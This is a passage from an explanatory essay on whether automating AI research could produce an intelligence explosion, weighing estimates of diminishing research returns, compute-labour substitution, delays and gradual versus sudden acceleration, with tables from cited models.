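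The links can also weaken over time. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, training would still need half as much as before, so progress would speed up briefly and then stall. Some gains also have a limit. For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

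AI might also get better at AI research without improving much at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because a computer can quickly check whether a training program runs faster. Mathematics and software might then advance very quickly while medicine changed little.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

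AI companies have already made some of the easiest discoveries, such as removing duplicated text from training data and better balancing model size with the amount of data. In farming, computer chips and drug development, keeping up a steady pace of progress has taken more and more research.

Economists measure the diminishing returns to research with a number r, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency lets the same computers do twice as much research. If nothing else holds progress back, it therefore speeds up when r is above one and slows down when r is below one.

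*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates of r and adds a new one for the cost of running AI models.

| What was improving | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Efficiency of AI on fixed tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

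Most central estimates of r are above one, but only the range for language models excludes values below one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, calculates what values between 1.2 and 1.9 would mean. If r stayed that high after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

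This is much faster than in the example with a total of 1.2, partly because automation would also add a huge workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company, which employs thousands of people, has enough computers to do the work of at least millions of top researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models.

There is little sign that AI research had reached the threshold by mid-2026. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research effort by at least 15%. They also estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. Since they put r at about one, research effort has to double each time efficiency does to keep up the pace. An increase of 15% per point, compounded over 4.5 points, roughly doubles it.

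The actual figure seems to have been lower. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If staff went from no uplift to the fourfold uplift they reported for Mythos Preview, each point added about 9%. Doubling efficiency would then multiply research effort by only about 1.5. Even 9% is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate their gains and because research effort includes computing power as well as labour.

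The twelvefold uplift that some Anthropic staff reported in October doesn't change this much. At about 29 points a year, the company's models would have gained about 17 points since the March poll, when the uplift was fourfold. That is a rise in uplift of about 7% per point, if Anthropic's version of the index has the same scale. Progress at Anthropic could have doubled in pace without being self-sustaining, because the company kept adding computing power and AI was helping more than before.

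In a note for METR, two researchers say they are least certain about how much the search for better algorithms speeds up as AI becomes more capable. They call their calibration very loose and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### Can more thinking make up for too few experiments?

If AI suddenly supplied a million researchers, they would have to share the same computers for their experiments. They could choose better experiments and waste fewer, but at some point they might have to wait for computing time. The speedup therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and computing power.

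In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to estimate how well computing and employees substitute for each other. They use 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. If a company buys much more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages, the two are probably good substitutes.

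They fit the data in two ways and get opposite answers:

- **Computing power as such:** when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies used about 2.6% more research compute per employee. This gives σ = 2.58, so labour and compute are good substitutes.
- **Experiments near the size of the best models:** taking into account the size of each company's training runs gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Labour can then do almost nothing to replace experiments.

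The results differ because computing got cheaper while the largest experiments got more expensive. Suppose the price of computing falls to a tenth, but the best models need a hundred times as much of it. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much. If a company spends a growing share of its budget on computing, it may be replacing labour with cheaper computing, or it may be paying for full-size experiments that its researchers can't do without.

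Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first fit were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. But the second fit depends more heavily on their weakest data. They assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. Assuming the wrong ratio would not bias the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

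The choice has large consequences for fully automated research. If σ is above one, acceleration sustains itself as long as r exceeds one. If σ is below one, adding AI researchers eventually stops helping when the supply of computing is fixed. Acceleration would then continue only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that human researchers could have sustained it by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

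Greenblatt's rule of thumb, with an exponent of 0.55 on labour, corresponds to the intermediate case, where σ = 1. In that case, r has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, and only the table's central estimate for language models does. By the same rule, making research on algorithms a hundred times faster without more computing power for experiments would take more than 4,000 times as much labour.

Some AI researchers expected an even smaller speed-up. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine that 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, did all the work, which would increase research labour 900-fold. They thought overall AI progress might become 2 to 20 times faster, whereas Greenblatt's rule and Redwood's assumption about training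 runs together give about 28 times.

Most of the five interviewees named the time it takes to run experiments as the main obstacle. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computers. Small experiments can help, but some methods work only in large models. Others expected large gains from avoiding subtle mistakes or choosing only the most informative experiments. This is weak evidence, because the interviewers found all five people through their own contacts and spoke to them in March 2024, before coding agents were common.

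AI might also ease the bottleneck. If it could accurately predict how a method would perform in a large model from a test a thousandth of the size, the same computers could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. More efficient algorithms could also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, if a company studied models of a fixed ability instead of ever larger ones. The number of useful experiments would then grow along with the number of AI researchers, and a low σ would matter much less.

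Some delays would remain. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. A company might improve an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much better the model can get that way.

### What if AI pays for more computers?

These calculations mostly hold the supply of computers fixed. Over several years, revenue from AI could pay for more computers, and AI could help design better chips. A 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, includes this wider loop. In this model, growth becomes explosive if every dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

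Whether it does depends on labour's share of income, how quickly returns to research diminish, and how many tasks AI can do in each sector. Using historical estimates of diminishing returns, they find that AI would have to do only 13% of tasks in every sector. Doing 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Research on computer hardware matters especially, because returns have historically diminished more slowly there than in other research.

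Under Korinek and colleagues' starting values, AI was doing about 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026, so 13% is not extreme automation. But the 13% figure assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1, so the remaining human tasks never limit output. With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, those tasks would limit it.

Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but find that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, because the bottlenecks keep shrinking. Just above the threshold for explosive growth, it might take many decades for growth to become extreme. In one rough calculation without bottlenecks, fully automated software research and a little automation elsewhere would make output infinite within six years.

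The model has mixed implications for Proposition B. It allows explosive growth while people still do most tasks, so full automation may not be necessary. But it suggests that automating AI research alone could have less effect than automating it together with chip design and some ordinary work.

### Could people stay and progress still become that fast?

A modest rise in the pace can have enormous effects if it lasts. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use is that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so that training a model of a given ability takes a third as much computing power. After three years:

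3 × 3 × 3 = 27

If the logarithm of efficiency grew twice as fast, efficiency would rise ninefold each year:

9 × 9 × 9 = 729

Algorithms would then be 27 times as efficient as they would have been at the old pace. People could still be directing all the research, as they were when the pace at Anthropic roughly doubled.

Yet progress is still only twice as fast. At the old rate, the 729-fold gain would have taken six years instead of three. Proposition B is about the pace, so this example doesn't refute it, but it does make B less important, because a company with a lasting twofold advantage could get far ahead of its rivals without reaching a tenfold pace.

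Efficiency is also different from usefulness. On the Epoch index, a 27-fold gain in efficiency corresponds to about 21 points and a 729-fold gain to about 43. How much more people could do with a better model would depend on the task.

The share of research work that people do can keep shrinking, but the argument that gains stay modest until the last human step disappears relies on Amdahl's law, which treats that share as fixed. Tadepalli's model covers the case where it shrinks.

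Suppose a company's computers can do a thousand times as much research as its staff. The model calculates total research output for different shares of tasks that AI can do, assuming the company divides human and AI labour between tasks as well as possible. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61 as a central value for substitution between research tasks.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | Research output if σ = 0 | Research output if σ = 0.61 |
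|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 210 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 960 times |
| 100% | 1,001 times | 1,001 times |

In the middle column, removing the last 1% of human work raises output tenfold. In the right-hand column, output has already risen by two orders of magnitude while people still do a tenth of the tasks, and the last step adds almost nothing. Proposition B is close to true in the first case and false in the second, at least for the amount of research.

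If computing power for experiments stayed the same, the pace of discovery would rise by less than the amount of research labour. By Greenblatt's rule, 210 times the labour would make research on algorithms about 19 times faster, and 1,001 times the labour would make it about 45 times faster, both short of a hundredfold gain.

Tadepalli also finds that acceleration can sustain itself even if AI never takes over every research task, provided AI improves quickly enough in two ways. It has to keep taking over more of the remaining human tasks, which would otherwise hold back progress. It also has to do more research with the same computers, because otherwise taking on more tasks only leaves less computing power for each.

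Tadepalli uses the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests to estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks. In his central estimate, the condition on this speed is comfortably met, but the efficiency condition is only just met (r = 1.07 in the earlier table). When he varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. That share depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability that both will hold in reality. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, which may be the most serious bottleneck.

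The margin for the first condition may also be less comfortable than it seems. At Tadepalli's central rate, the work that AI can't do would shrink by about 92% a year. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that needed more than high-level supervision fell from 99% in March 2026 to 74% in August. At Tadepalli's rate, it would have fallen to about 35%. If the slower rate is right and his other inputs stay the same, this condition is also close to its threshold. But companies may not yet use AI for everything it can do, so the comparison could understate AI's progress.

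### A sudden jump or a steady climb?

The best argument for a sudden change at full automation is that some human steps may limit research no matter how much of everything else is added. If every project needs a person to decide whether a result is real, thousands of agents can produce results faster, but those results will have to wait for that decision. Once AI can make the decision equally well, results no longer have to wait for a person. Every improvement in software or chips then also adds to the number of complete researchers, which it could not do while the supply of people was fixed.

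This would be a much sharper change than the same improvement in AI had produced a year earlier. Data from when people were still involved could then be a very poor guide to what follows, just as the speed of mechanical calculators was a poor guide to the speed of stored-program computers.

Research might speed up gradually because it consists of many different tasks. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* argues that automation will be more gradual where tasks are varied, take a long time or require data from the physical world. AI would take over such tasks one after another, and people could spend more time on those that remain. By the time AI could do the last task, it would already be doing nearly everything else. Forethought expects software research to change more suddenly than chip production, because the tasks in software research are less varied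 and entirely virtual.

Delays also make the change more gradual. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. Suppose each gain leads to another 1.5 times as large, but only after six months of training and testing a new model. The gains then can't grow by more than a factor of 1.5 every six months, however many AI researchers there are. They also stop growing once new discoveries become hard enough to find, unless a breakthrough opens a new approach.

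*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* falls between these arguments. It predicts a significant further acceleration around the time AI surpasses the best people in broad areas of science and engineering, but says its results depend heavily on guesswork.

The evidence fits a steady climb somewhat better. Progress at Anthropic had already sped up when AI was completing only a minority of the research with little supervision, and other companies also report growing use of agents before full automation. But an early climb doesn't rule out a later jump, since output in the column for σ = 0 also rises steadily from 2 to 10 to 100 times before the final jump.

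The two views make different predictions about what happens as AI's share of research rises from, say, 80% to 95%:

- **A jump is more likely** if projects increasingly wait for people, researchers spend nearly all their time on a few tasks, and extra agents add little. Removing people from a whole project would then make it many times faster without making the results worse.
- **A climb is more likely** if output keeps rising as AI takes over each further group of tasks, and projects without people finish only slightly sooner than those with a little human steering.

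A company could test this directly by randomly assigning similar projects to agents steered by people or agents working alone, giving both groups the same computing budget, and comparing how many usable results each group produces. If the agents working alone were much faster, that would be strong evidence for B, at least for that kind of research.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring the compute bottleneck by giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power for experiments. The trial could use AI labour as a cheaper substitute for extra staff. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. If doubling the researchers helped little unless compute doubled too, even full automation would probably bring much less than a hundredfold gain.

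Rising benchmark scores can't settle this question. In Burtsev's model, progress can be fast without sustaining itself, for example because a company buys more computers, and it can begin to sustain itself before the pace visibly changes. Comparing several generations of models would give better evidence, by showing whether each one speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of new discoveries. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing how quickly AI becomes more efficient would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.
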